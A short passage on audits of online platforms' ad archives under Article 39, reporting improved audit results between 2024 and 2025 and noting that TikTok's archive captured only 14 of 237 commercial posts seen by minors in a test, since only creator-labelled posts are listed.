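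Ad archives have become more complete, if the auditors are right. Negative conclusions on Article 39 fell from about 63% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, although auditors still found some archives difficult to use. But an archive of formal ads leaves out most of the commercial material in the TikTok test. TikTok also lists commercial posts in its archive, but only if their creators have labelled them. Creators had labelled 14 of the 237 commercial posts that the minors saw, so researchers who searched the archive would not have found the other 223.
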